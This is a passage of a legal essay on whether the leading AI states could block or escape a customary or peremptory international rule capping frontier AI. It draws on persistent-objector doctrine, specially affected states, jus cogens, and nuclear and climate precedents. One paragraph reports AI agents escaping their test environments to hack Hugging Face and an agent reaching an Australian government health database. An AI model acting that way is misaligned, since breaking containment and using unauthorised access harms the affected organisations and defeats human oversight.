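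The nuclear weapons ban treaty came into force in 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), while all nine nuclear-armed states remained outside.

Those nine are not parties to the treaty and have no duties under it, so their concern is customary law. In October 2018, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly said of the treaty that they did not accept "any claim that it contributes to the development of customary international law" (UK government, *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*). NATO made similar statements in 2017 and 2020, and *The NATO Brussels Communiqué* (Grant, 2021) records that it repeated its opposition to the treaty at its 2021 Brussels summit. The *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered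 at the UN on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States, repeated almost the same wording.

These statements fit Conclusion 15 closely. The governments objected from the day states adopted the treaty, when hardly anyone could have thought that a customary ban already existed. They publicly named the legal effect they rejected, and they have repeated the objection since. Chatham House, a London research institute, judged NATO's approach effective and advised the allies to reaffirm it at important moments, such as meetings of the treaty's parties. That advice is sensible for any objector, because if a customary ban emerged in twenty years, a state that had said nothing since 2018 would have a weaker claim than one that had kept protesting.

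For now, though, these states can argue that no customary rule exists, and they need the doctrine only if that argument fails. Chatham House thought it unlikely that the treaty could contribute to a customary ban at all. In 1996, the International Court of Justice found that many states' continued reliance on deterrence was hampering the emergence of a specific customary rule against using nuclear weapons. Judge Schwebel, in a dissent that Dumberry quotes, wrote that this was not the practice of "a lone and secondary persistent objector" but of five major powers and their allies. With that much opposition, there is no general practice to establish a rule from which they would need an exemption.

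The doctrine would matter if the opposition shrank. Suppose eight of the nine gave up their weapons and came to regard the ban as law, but France did not. A customary ban might then form, and France would have to rely on its record of objection since 2017 to show that it was not bound. France would probably succeed unless the ban had become peremptory.

The treaty's supporters have not conceded the wider argument. Their first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a fallacy and urged all non-parties to join, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). But urging states to join means asking for their consent, which gives little support to the idea that the ban already binds states outside the treaty.

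### Objecting too late

Once a customary rule exists, a state can no longer gain an exemption by objecting. Green's reasons are that late exits would make the law unstable and that exceptions should be rare. Other states may also have arranged their affairs around the rule. A state that objects at this stage is in effect trying to change the law, as Elias notes, and it cannot do that alone.

Requiring a state to object while a rule is forming is fair enough if the state watched the rule form and kept quiet, but harder to defend if it had no reason to speak. A committee of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, concluded in 2000 that the exemption for persistent objectors does not cover states that took up an activity only after the rule on it was established. A country that launches its first satellite decades after a custom on satellites has formed would have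 to follow it, although the country may have had no interest in the subject when an objection would have counted.

Bradley and Gulati argue in *Withdrawing from International Custom* (2010) that a state should sometimes be able to withdraw from an established custom. The orthodox position, which they call the Mandatory View, is that no state may ever do so. For at least part of custom, they favour a Default View, under which a state could withdraw from some rules after giving public notice.

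Bradley and Gulati compare custom with treaties. Governments negotiate and ratify treaties, yet many treaties let a party leave. A state can withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice, for example. Custom involves no negotiation or ratification, yet under the Mandatory View a state can never leave it. They also find this view inconsistent with the persistent objector doctrine, which lets a state opt out early. They ask why the doctrine allows this if opting out is so harmful, and they see no obvious reason why consent would require an early exit but not a later one.

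Bradley and Gulati also make a historical argument. Several leading jurists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries thought that states could withdraw from some customs, and early decisions of the US Supreme Court took the same view. The Mandatory View, which denies states that right, became dominant only in the twentieth century, after a shift that began when European powers controlled most of Asia and Africa. Bradley and Gulati suggest that it may have served to bind new states to rules that a few powerful states had already made. On their account, the exception for early objectors came later, when the older powers feared losing control of law-making to the new states. It protected the older powers against future rules without giving the new states a way out of existing ones. This history weakens the claim that custom has always worked this way, though it does not show that the rule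 is a bad one today.

Allowing states to withdraw from a customary rule would let them reject it openly if they found it outdated, instead of breaking it. It would also let new states refuse customs they had no part in making. The danger is that states would withdraw just when a rule became burdensome. Requiring notice would give other states time to adjust, but it would not help much if the rule worked only when everyone followed it.

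Bradley and Gulati accept that some areas of custom should restrict withdrawal, and they would even consider denying early objectors an exemption from certain rules. The case for allowing withdrawal depends heavily on who is harmed when a state leaves. A government would have good reason to hesitate before withdrawing from a custom protecting diplomats, because it would put its own diplomats at risk. But if it withdrew from a customary limit on catching a shared fish stock, it could take more fish while its neighbours held back. Their proposal to allow withdrawal is persuasive for the first kind of rule, but for the second it would let the states most tempted to leave do so legally.

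## Whether the states leading in AI can block a customary rule on it

A state that opposes an emerging custom may be able to block the rule entirely, as well as exempt itself from it. Under the specially affected states doctrine, a practice becomes custom only if the states whose interests the rule affects most also follow it.

Whether an objecting state can block a customary rule or only exempt itself matters to every other state. Suppose the 150 parties to the AI treaty keep to their cap on training for fifteen years, and most non-parties come to follow it and regard it as law, but one holdout keeps objecting. If the holdout can only exempt itself as a persistent objector, a customary cap forms and binds every other state. If it can stop the custom from forming, the other non-parties are not bound either, and any of them could invite the holdout's companies to train systems above the cap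 on its territory.

Blocking a rule may also take less effort than escaping one. A persistent objector has to object early, clearly and repeatedly, and then prove that it did. But whoever asserts a custom has to prove that it exists, which is hard if an important state has never followed it. *Beyond Headcounts*, a Völkerrechtsblog essay on custom in the law of war, says such dissent has its effect while a rule is forming, because a general custom needs the specially affected states to converge on it.

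### The North Sea judgment

The doctrine comes from two consecutive paragraphs of the North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, which held that West Germany was not bound by a boundary rule in a convention it had not ratified. In paragraph 73, the International Court of Justice (1969) accepted that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough by itself to make its rule general law, provided that the participants included the specially affected states. Under paragraph 74, even a short period of practice can create a custom if it is uniform enough and includes the practice of those same states. With 150 parties, the AI treaty would have wide participation, but it could still fail both tests if the holdout counted as specially affected.

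The judges did not define the term, but they hinted at its meaning when they counted ratifications. They made allowance for landlocked states, which had no interest in joining a convention on the seabed off a country's coast. Kevin Jon Heller notes in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (2018) that Judge Lachs, who dissented, counted 26 landlocked states out of 130. That left 104 states with a coast, many of them poor or militarily weak. So the doctrine began as a way to set aside states with nothing at stake, regardless of their power.

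The judgment also leaves open how many specially affected states it takes to block a rule. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018) reads the judgment as making their acceptance necessary but not sufficient for a new rule, and quotes a commentator who thinks several of them can prevent a custom by objecting, though one alone may not. Heller treats specially affected states as each other's legal equals, and so requires a bare majority of them to support a new rule.

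In 1995, Samoa gave the International Court of Justice a good argument against letting a single state veto a customary rule. It said that South Africa surely regarded itself as the state most specially affected by a rule against apartheid, yet the world did not wait for South Africa to agree. Heller points out that most lawyers who accept the standard theory think a norm has to become custom before it can become peremptory. If they are right, an ordinary custom against apartheid must have formed first, over South Africa's objection, so the ban's status as a peremptory norm would not make it a special case.

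### Nuclear deterrence and the missing ban

The 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons is the most important test of whether powerful states can keep a prohibition from becoming custom. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of these weapons, and Samoa took part in the proceedings.

The states that favoured a ban first pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which they took as evidence that even the nuclear powers believed such use to be illegal. Other states replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen. The International Court of Justice (1996) declined to judge deterrence, but noted that a number of states had practised it for most of the Cold War and still did. Because states were "profoundly divided"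 over what fifty years of non-use meant, the Court could not find the necessary *opinio juris*.

Supporters of a ban also cited a long series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Opponents answered that the resolutions were not binding and that many states besides the nuclear powers had not approved them. The Court saw a "nascent" *opinio juris* in favour of a ban, but found that the practice of deterrence was still too strong for a customary ban to have emerged.

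The United States had asked for a broader ruling, arguing that custom "could not be created over the objection of the nuclear weapon States", which it called the most specially affected. Britain made a similar argument but also counted states that had nuclear weapons stationed on their territory. The Court adopted neither version. Heller considers whether the Court's remark about deterrence referred indirectly to the doctrine of specially affected states, since only nuclear powers can practise deterrence, but finds this reading unconvincing. Even if it were correct, it would not settle which states count as specially affected or whether their opposition always blocks a rule.

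Several judges rejected the American argument. Judge Shahabuddeen wrote that for a weapon able to destroy all states, the test depends "not on the ownership of the weapon, but on the consequences of its use". Every state is equally affected under that test. Judge Weeramantry took a similar view in another dissent, and Judge Shi warned that unduly emphasizing the practice of states that relied on deterrence would violate the equality of states.

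The advisory opinion therefore shows that a group of states can keep a ban from forming if they openly maintain a contrary practice for decades while the rest of the world is divided about the law. It does not establish that the group's status gave it a veto. A single country that refused an AI cap everyone else accepted would be in a much weaker position than the nuclear powers and their allies were.

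The dispute over deep seabed mining is closer to AI in one respect, because few countries had the technology. The developing countries of the Group of 77 claimed that custom already prohibited any state from exploiting the deep seabed on its own. Legal scholars whom Heller cites replied that the specially affected states, meaning those able to mine, had not accepted the rule. If that reasoning is sound, a large majority of states cannot create a customary rule about a technology when the few states that have it object. But the reasoning assumes that having the technology makes a state specially affected, which is the point in dispute.

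### The International Law Commission's compromise

When the International Law Commission restated the law of custom, its special rapporteur, Michael Wood, at first proposed to mention specially affected states in the conclusions, but the Commission moved them to the commentary. The earlier version of the commentary called their participation "an important factor" and used the term "specially affected states" only in a footnote. In the final version, the International Law Commission (2018) called their participation an "indispensable factor" and put the term in the commentary's main text, but added that it does not refer to a state's relative power.

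Some members of the International Law Commission disliked the whole idea. Dire Tladi of South Africa argued that even the original example was too narrow. The further coastal states extend their continental shelves, the less seabed remains in the area that belongs to no state, so landlocked states stand to lose too. According to a summary record, another member still did not find the concept particularly problematic after hearing Tladi's argument.

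In comments that the United Nations published in 2018, the United States, Israel and the Netherlands asked the Commission to include specially affected states in its conclusions. Israel and the Netherlands also wanted those states' practice to carry more weight than that of other states. Israel added that if nobody could identify any practice by specially affected states, this should count as evidence that no rule existed. That would make it very hard for a custom on a new technology to form before the leading states had acted.

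China also asked for fuller consideration of these states, whether big or small, rich or poor, but only if they had both a concrete interest in the rules of a given field and "actual influence" over their formation. A small country exposed to accidents caused by foreign AI would easily meet the first condition but might well lack the influence to meet the second. The two countries that now lead in AI had each asked for a stronger version of the doctrine, and the Commission accepted only part of what they asked for.

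### Developers or everyone at risk

The United States has used the doctrine to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful countries, although neither the International Court of Justice nor scholars had worked out what it meant. Heller tries to do so by distinguishing states that are specially affected through practice, because they engage in the activity, from states that are specially affected through effect, because the activity has distinctive consequences for them. Turkey, for example, is specially affected through practice by refugee law, because it processes refugees, and through effect by the law on how armies fight, because wars drive refugees into Turkey. Heller concludes that a coherent version of the doctrine would give countries in the Global South significant power over custom. *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (Sulaiman, 2025) likewise argues that these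 countries can use the doctrine to strengthen their voice.

Several examples support counting the states that a practice affects as well as those that engage in it. On foreign investment, the International Law Commission's commentary names both the countries that receive capital and those that export it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of the customary law of war counted both the states that often provide humanitarian aid and the states whose people need it. The Netherlands suggested in 2014 that a rule on advanced weapons may specially affect states that lack them but might face them in a war.

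Some sources also support counting mainly the states that have a technology. In the same study, the Red Cross treated states developing blinding laser weapons as specially affected by a rule on those weapons. The lawyer Hugh Thirlway wrote that the relevant states for outer space would presumably be those "actually or potentially" in control of the assets needed to explore it.

For frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones, the practice approach picks out the states that develop them, chiefly the United States and China. Thirlway's "potentially" would add countries with enough money and computing power to catch up. The effect approach picks out the states that these systems could harm. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two incidents. In July 2026, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke out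 of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia did not build the agent, but it has an obvious interest in any rule about controlling such systems.

If China and nearly all other states accepted the training cap as law and the United States alone refused, whether a custom could form would depend on which states count as specially affected and how many of them it takes to block a rule.

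| Who is specially affected | If any one of them can block the rule | If a majority of them must support it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | No custom | No custom, since one out of two is not a majority |
| Ten states that train frontier systems or soon could | No custom | A custom can form |
| Every state exposed to the harm | No custom | A custom can form |

In the last row, allowing any one state to block the rule would give every state a veto, but custom does not require unanimous consent. Anyone who counts all exposed states as specially affected therefore has to accept that a rule can form over the objections of some of them. Alternatively, one could argue that no state is *specially* affected by a danger that threatens every state, so the doctrine does not apply. The United States would have no veto in that case either.

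Counting effects seems the better approach. It fits the coastal states in the North Sea case, and counting only the two AI superpowers would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's warning about power. However, removing the veto does not supply the practice that a custom needs. The Commission expects the participating states to include those that had a chance to apply the rule. Well over a hundred countries could keep to a training cap because they have no means of exceeding it, and their restraint would prove as little as fifty years without nuclear war did in 1996. Exposed states can contribute their legal opinion by protesting that a developer's conduct is unlawful, but the practice would still have to come largely from countries with frontier companies. If the largest of them openly ignored the cap, many lawyers would doubt that the practice was general, whatever they thought of the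 doctrine.

### What governments have said and done about AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the September 2026 General Debate, the annual round of speeches at the UN General Assembly. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it. Control, accountability and fair access were prominent themes, but a government can talk about control without making any claim about the law.

When speakers have been more specific, they have mostly asked for new rules. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Panama called for an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Sierra Leone wanted a framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding "such immense power over the rest of the world". China urged governments to reach a consensus on global AI governance, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine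 It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. These requests suggest that the speakers think the rules do not exist yet.

The United States took the opposite side in the same debate. Its representative said the country would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, and called concern about so-called existential risks a danger to progress. A year later, when the Council met to discuss the risks of frontier AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation reported that China again took the opposing position.

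Two days after that meeting, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel is the most concrete practice the two leading developers share, but it is weak evidence of *opinio juris*. Rivals have good reasons to open such a channel even if no law requires it, and the Commission excludes practice that states follow purely for convenience or political expediency.

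If the United States and China both began to warn third countries about escaped AI systems and said that international law obliged them to, a narrow customary duty to notify might develop. In its 2000 statement on custom, the International Law Association took the view that a rule does not need the participation of most states if all the major interests are represented. A duty that both countries accepted would therefore become custom much more easily than a cap that either of them opposed.

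AI companies have also made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. A company's conduct is not state practice, so these commitments affect customary law only through how governments respond to them. If anything, a government that accepts a voluntary commitment treats the company as free to decide the matter for itself.

Few binding treaties deal specifically with AI. The best known is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024 and aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap AI training, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. A treaty's existence also does not prove that a customary rule exists, since states may make a treaty because there is no general rule, as the United Nations commentaries point out.

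Nothing in this record shows that states believe customary law already restricts the development of frontier AI. The North Sea judgment suggests that a court would demand strong evidence. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen seabed boundaries that followed their preferred method, including some drawn by states outside the convention. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that those states thought the law required them to use it. A convincing AI example would be a government that halted a profitable training run and explained that customary law forbade it. A state is more likely to be acting from a sense of legal duty when it gives something up, and an explicit statement of legal belief is the clearest evidence.

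### Whether the United States is building a record of objection

If a rule did emerge, the United States would probably argue first that the rule could not have formed without American participation. If that failed, it would have to rely on the persistent objector doctrine. Its record so far is good on timing and publicity, since it has objected before any rule exists, in front of the whole Security Council, and repeated the objection a year later.

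The United States has objected to "centralized control" by international bodies and to "global governance." Both phrases describe institutions, but a customary rule needs no institution. A custom could, for example, require each state to test frontier systems on its own territory before their release. The United States could follow that rule through its own agencies without giving any international body control over AI. Its statements of 2025 and 2026 would support a claim to be exempt from a duty to submit to an international regulator. They would be much less useful against the testing rule, because other governments could fairly say that the United States had never clearly refused to be bound by it.

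The United States could also lose its exemption if it does not object consistently. It signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and agreed in 2026 to discuss AI risks with China. It did not accept a limit on training in either case, so neither act defeats an objection to such a limit. But a future administration might support binding international limits, and a single clear statement of that support could end the exemption.

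A state could object more carefully by naming the rule and its legal effect. The nuclear powers did this when they denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons was contributing to customary law. In its statements on AI at the Security Council, as reported, the United States rejected a way of governing AI but did not mention custom. It still has time to be more precise, since no customary limit on frontier AI appears close to forming.

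## Peremptory norms and a possible ban on catastrophically dangerous AI

If a ban on some kind of AI became a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, it would bind the United States and any other holdout, no matter how persistently they had objected. Peremptory status is therefore the most powerful of the doctrines for binding a state that refuses, but few norms have attained it.

### The definition and the two-step test

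Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory if "the international community of States as a whole" accepts and recognises it as one that allows no derogation and that only a later norm of the same kind can change. States derogate from a rule when they agree to set it aside between themselves, as they can with most customary rules. Two neighbours may agree to let each other's boats fish in their territorial waters, for example, but they cannot agree to supply each other with slaves. Article 53 makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, an existing treaty becomes void and terminates if it conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerges later.

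Neither article lists any peremptory norms. The fullest guide to identifying them is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with commentaries. It splits the definition in Article 53 into two steps.

First, the norm must already be part of general international law, with equal force for every state. Most peremptory norms began as custom. The Commission accepts that a treaty provision or a general principle of law could also be the basis for one, but it found little practice to support either.

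Second, states must accept the norm as peremptory, which goes beyond *opinio juris*. A government may believe that the law gives foreign diplomats immunity and also that two states could agree to waive it.

In Buell v. Mitchell (2001), a US federal appeals court considered whether a peremptory norm forbade the death penalty. It noted that only 61 countries, about 32 percent, had completely abolished capital punishment. The court reasoned that abolition was therefore not even a rule of customary law, so it could not be a peremptory norm.

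At the second step, the International Law Commission requires acceptance by a "very large and representative majority of States". It gives no number, but a simple majority is not enough and unanimity is not required. The acceptance must also extend across regions, legal systems and cultures. Only the views of states count towards it. A letter from every leading AI researcher calling for a ban might help to explain why governments accepted one, but it could not replace their acceptance.

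### The Commission's list and the consequences of peremptory status

The International Law Commission annexed a list of eight norms to its conclusions. Six are prohibitions: of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture. The other two are the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, and the right of self-determination. The Commission listed norms that it had called peremptory in earlier work, without applying its own test to any of them, and it says others may exist.

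If a ban on building catastrophically dangerous AI became a peremptory norm, an existing treaty between two allies to build such a system together would terminate, or lose only the offending part if the rest could fairly stand without it. Neither ally could exempt itself by having persistently objected to the ban, an argument the United States lost in Domingues. Nor could either plead necessity, for instance by arguing that a rival was about to build the system first. Any state could hold them responsible, even one that had suffered no harm. If the breach was gross or systematic, all states would have to cooperate by lawful means to end it and would be barred from helping to maintain the situation it created. That might rule out selling the allies chips.

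But a norm's peremptory status does not give a court jurisdiction. In 2006 the International Court of Justice held that the fact that a dispute concerned genocide was not enough to let it hear a case against Rwanda. The Commission's recommended procedure for challenging a treaty is also slow. The challenger notifies the other states and normally waits at least three months. If one of them objects, the two sides look for a settlement. If they have not reached one after a year and the objector offers to go to court, the challenger should wait for the ruling.

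### Governments' objections to the conclusions

Governments argued over nearly every part of this scheme. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Tackle Identification, Application of Peremptory Norms-Jus Cogens Concept* summarises a debate in the General Assembly's legal committee in October 2022. Russia said that no international obligation can arise against a state's will, and doubted that the Commission could reconcile this principle with refusing to exempt persistent objectors. Cyprus defended the refusal, arguing that peremptory norms rank above other rules.

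Britain argued that if certain states, particularly those specially affected, object while a customary rule is forming, their objections bear on whether the international community as a whole has accepted the rule as peremptory. On this view, a state's objection may help prevent a rule from becoming peremptory, but it does not exempt the state if the rule becomes peremptory anyway.

States also disagreed about how large a majority must accept a norm for it to become peremptory. Viet Nam wanted acceptance from states at different levels of development, as well as from different regions and legal systems. A year later, according to the United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session*, Saudi Arabia said that all states must accept a norm. China opposed lowering the criteria. India thought some of the listed norms were poorly defined and asked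 for the list to be deleted.

The Commission had asked the UN General Assembly to annex the conclusions to a resolution and commend them to states. In December 2023, the Assembly instead adopted *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), which only takes note of the conclusions and, in a separate paragraph, of governments' comments on them. Mexico refused to join the consensus and complained that it had never seen "such a watered-down resolution" from the committee. Lebanon, speaking for a group of countries, blamed a "vocal minority".

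The conclusions are not binding, so governments' complaints do not invalidate them. Most of the governments that complained also accepted that peremptory norms exist. But a coalition that used the Commission's test to bind a state that rejected an AI ban would be relying on a test that several powerful states had already disputed.

### Why a norm would bind a state that rejects it

If acceptance by states makes a norm peremptory, it is hard to see how the norm can bind a state that never accepted it. Suppose 190 states accept that slavery is forbidden and one does not. Their acceptance explains why the 190 are bound, but it does not obviously explain why the remaining state would be.

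One answer is that the community of states can make law by a very large majority. In the Commission's 1966 debates, Antonio de Luna, one of its members, described *jus cogens* as law that states create "not as individuals but as organs of the international community". This view fits the legal test well but does not explain where the majority got its authority. The Vienna Convention cannot have granted that authority over every state, since France voted against the Convention, largely because of Article 53, and has never joined. Besson objects to majority voting among states because their populations are so unequal, and that objection applies here too.

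Another answer, based on public order, is that some rules may be so basic that without them there would be no international legal system in which to claim a right to refuse. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2004 when it called peremptory norms "indispensable to the existence of public international law". Pavel similarly argues that sovereign equality depends on rules no state may decline. This answer works very well for aggression but is harder to apply to torture, because international law existed for centuries while governments tortured people.

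In the 2022 debate, Armenia gave the natural-law answer that these norms rest on moral law rather than state practice. Slavery would be wrong even if every government approved of it, so one government's approval makes no difference. This theory explains better than any other why apartheid South Africa could not exempt itself by objecting. But it is hard to decide which moral truths have this legal effect, because many serious wrongs violate no peremptory norm and governments disagree about morality. The International Law Commission takes a middle position, treating fundamental values as part of the reason for a norm's status but also requiring evidence that states accept the norm as peremptory.

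The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent proposed a fourth answer in *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens* (2009). They treat the state as a trustee, or fiduciary, for the people subject to its power. A trustee's authority comes with duties that the trustee cannot waive. A financial trustee does not gain a right to steal from the fund by announcing that he rejects the rule against it. In the same way, a government has no authority to enslave or massacre its people, and rejecting the rule does not give it any. A great strength of the theory is that it explains why such rules bind a government without its consent. It is most persuasive about people under the state's own power, and needs more argument to cover foreigners.

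The theories are harder to apply to AI than to slavery. While a government defending slavery rejects the value behind the ban, a government refusing an AI ban would almost certainly agree that killing millions of people is wrong, and would deny that its system will do so. It might add that it is protecting its people from a rival. If its forecast is honest and reasonable, it is hard to accuse the government of betraying its trust or breaking the moral law. The public order theory does support a ban on anything that would destroy states altogether, but it does not show whether a particular system would.

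Wide acceptance therefore matters more for an AI ban than for a ban on slavery. When governments with different interests and advisers all conclude that a kind of system is too dangerous to build, their agreement is some evidence that it is. That evidence is much weaker if most of them have no AI industry, because they then lack the expertise to judge the danger and have nothing to lose from a ban.

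### Whether an AI ban could pass

A ban might provide that no state may develop, or let anyone under its jurisdiction develop, an AI system expected to cause mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Mass death is clear enough, but loss of control could describe either a system that resists shutdown or a slow transfer of decisions that governments chose to make. "Expected" is the hardest word to apply, because no government will announce that it expects its project to kill millions. The test could instead be what a reasonable government would expect, but then someone has to decide how likely the disaster must be. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is an appalling risk, yet in ordinary speech people don't "expect" something that has a one-in-ten chance of happening.

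Vagueness would not necessarily prevent the ban from becoming a peremptory norm. The Commission did not define the scope of the norms on its list, and states still argue about what counts as aggression. Those norms have clear central cases, and the ban would too. If a government's own safety institute reported that an AI system would probably escape and kill millions, and the government ordered the system's completion anyway, few people would hesitate to call that a breach. But most of the danger probably comes from governments and companies that believe, sincerely or because it suits them, that their systems are safe, and the ban would constrain them much less.

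A cap on computing power, like the one in the 150-state treaty, would be far easier to apply. But it would make a poor peremptory norm, because caps on a fast-moving technology need frequent revision and only another peremptory norm could change the number. A more sensible arrangement would put the general prohibition in peremptory law and the figures in a treaty, although those figures would not bind states that refused to join.

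The ban currently fails the first step because there is no evidence that states believe custom already restricts frontier AI. The nearest existing custom, the duty to prevent significant harm to other states, requires states to take care but does not forbid a technology.

If a customary ban did form, whether it could become peremptory without the leading AI states would depend on which states refused. If only the United States refused, the accepting majority could still include other Western countries, other wealthy countries and other common-law countries, so it would look representative under the Commission's test. The same could be true if only the United States and China refused, since neither is the sole representative of its region or level of development. If each brought thirty allies, the majority would not be very large and probably would not be representative.

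Britain's position would make the first two cases harder, because it gives more weight to the objections of specially affected states. Saudi Arabia's position would let any single state block the norm. The Commission's reading has more support in the history of Article 53. At the Vienna conference, the chair of the drafting committee explained that "as a whole" meant a very large majority would be enough.

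The leading developers would therefore have more power at the first step than at the second. They might keep a ban from becoming custom by openly breaking it, but once it had become custom, their objections might not be enough to stop other states from making it peremptory.

### Slavery and genocide, nuclear weapons and the environment

States abolished slavery one by one over more than a century and adopted a treaty against it in 1926. By the time the Commission cited the slave trade as an example of *jus cogens* in 1966, hardly any government would have defended slavery in public. The norm against genocide formed much faster. States adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and three years later the International Court of Justice called genocide a crime that "shocks the conscience of mankind". Governments have committed genocide since then, but they deny it rather than claim a right to it.

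Armenia argued that the listed norms would not have passed the Commission's test when courts first recognised them, because states followed the courts in accepting them. That may well be right, and a court might one day recognise a norm on AI in the same way. But the earlier courts were condemning conduct that governments were already unwilling to defend.

Nuclear weapons are different because the states that have them openly defend keeping them and, in extreme circumstances, using them. A ban on their use has not passed even the first step.

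Grave environmental harm is a closer comparison. A 1976 Commission draft treated prohibitions on such harm as peremptory, giving "massive pollution of the atmosphere or of the seas" as an example. The Commission left the environment off its 2022 list, which Portugal regretted. Burkina Faso, Vanuatu and others have since argued before the International Court of Justice that climate duties are or may be peremptory, while several states expressly denied it. Cerqueira's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* points out that the Court's 2025 climate opinion unanimously found that states owe these duties to the whole international community, but did not mention *jus cogens*.

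States might widely accept a ban on building AI expected to end human control, but the ban would do little unless they also agreed on which systems it covered. Governments would lose little by accepting the general rule, while the leading developers would lose a great deal by accepting that it forbids the systems they plan to build next. Climate policy has a similar problem, since no government claims a right to ruin the climate but nearly all claim a right to go on burning some fossil fuel.

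### Deriving the ban from existing norms

A lawyer might argue that existing law already forbids catastrophically dangerous AI, so states would not need to accept a new norm. That argument has to meet the requirements of each norm it relies on, including what the wrongdoer must intend or know.

| Existing norm | Intent or knowledge required | Main obstacle for an AI ban |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | A developer seeking profit or power may foresee deaths without aiming at them |
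| Crimes against humanity | Knowledge of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians | An accident during training is not an attack |
| Aggression | A state's deliberate use of armed force against another state | A system that escapes is not force the state chose to use |
| Basic rules of humanitarian law | Varies; covers deliberate and indiscriminate attacks | They apply only in armed conflict |
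| Self-determination | No particular intent | States dispute how far it applies outside colonial or foreign rule |
| Right to life | A threat to life that the state could reasonably foresee | It is not on the Commission's list |

The first four norms would apply to a state that built an AI system as a weapon and used it against a population, but not to a reckless developer, the main target of the proposed ban. The duty to prevent genocide has a lower threshold, since it arises once a state knows or should know of a serious risk that someone will commit genocide. But that person must intend to destroy a group.

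Self-determination might support a ban, because no people could choose its political system again if humans permanently lost control to AI. But Argentina told the legal committee in 2023 that the right belongs only to peoples under foreign subjugation, domination and exploitation. A court would have to extend the right well beyond that to cover a threat to every people at once.

The right to life fits recklessness best. In its General Comment 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interpreted the right as requiring states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. The treaty also forbids states to suspend the right in an emergency, but this does not make every duty under the right peremptory. Cerqueira argues that, under the Commission's criteria, peremptory status applies to prohibitions of particular conduct,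 such as torture, and not to the rights that the conduct violates. A duty to guard against foreseeable deaths also does not amount to a ban, since a state might meet it with strict testing.

The boldest model for a shortcut is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), an advisory opinion that Chile and Colombia requested. The judges reasoned that people need a stable ecosystem to enjoy any rights, including those that peremptory norms already protect, and that international law would undermine those protections if it did not categorically forbid irreversible damage to that ecosystem. They then applied the principle of effectiveness, that courts should interpret rights so that they achieve their purpose, and concluded that the ban is itself peremptory. Verfassungsblog (2026) called this step "legally audacious". The vote was four to three, according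 to IGSD's *Highlights Interamerican Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion on Climate Emergency* (2025).

The same argument can easily be made about AI, since people who are dead or permanently under a machine's control cannot enjoy their rights either. By this reasoning, the law must forbid building the machine. Markus Gehring defends the ruling in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025) and suggests that courts should interpret the requirement of acceptance more dynamically when human life on Earth faces an existential threat.

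The judges did not follow the Commission's method, as Gehring acknowledges. A prohibition can be indispensable without states having accepted it as peremptory. Judge Pérez Goldberg, dissenting, pointed out that in November 2023 the same court had spoken only of a need for "progressive recognition" of the norm, and asked how a consensus could have appeared in little more than a year. The court could at least draw on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states widely recognise as authoritative. Governments have no equally settled assessment of catastrophic risk from AI. Relaxing the requirement of acceptance would remove a safeguard while states disagree about whether the threat is real.

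The same reasoning would outlaw any use of nuclear weapons that risked all-out war, and the International Court of Justice did not go that far in 1996. It found that using them would generally violate humanitarian law, whose basic rules are on the Commission's list, but it could not decide whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use them. Nobody disputed that nuclear weapons could kill on a catastrophic scale, whereas a court deriving a ban on AI would also have to establish that the AI could do so.

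## Duties owed to all states and matters of common concern

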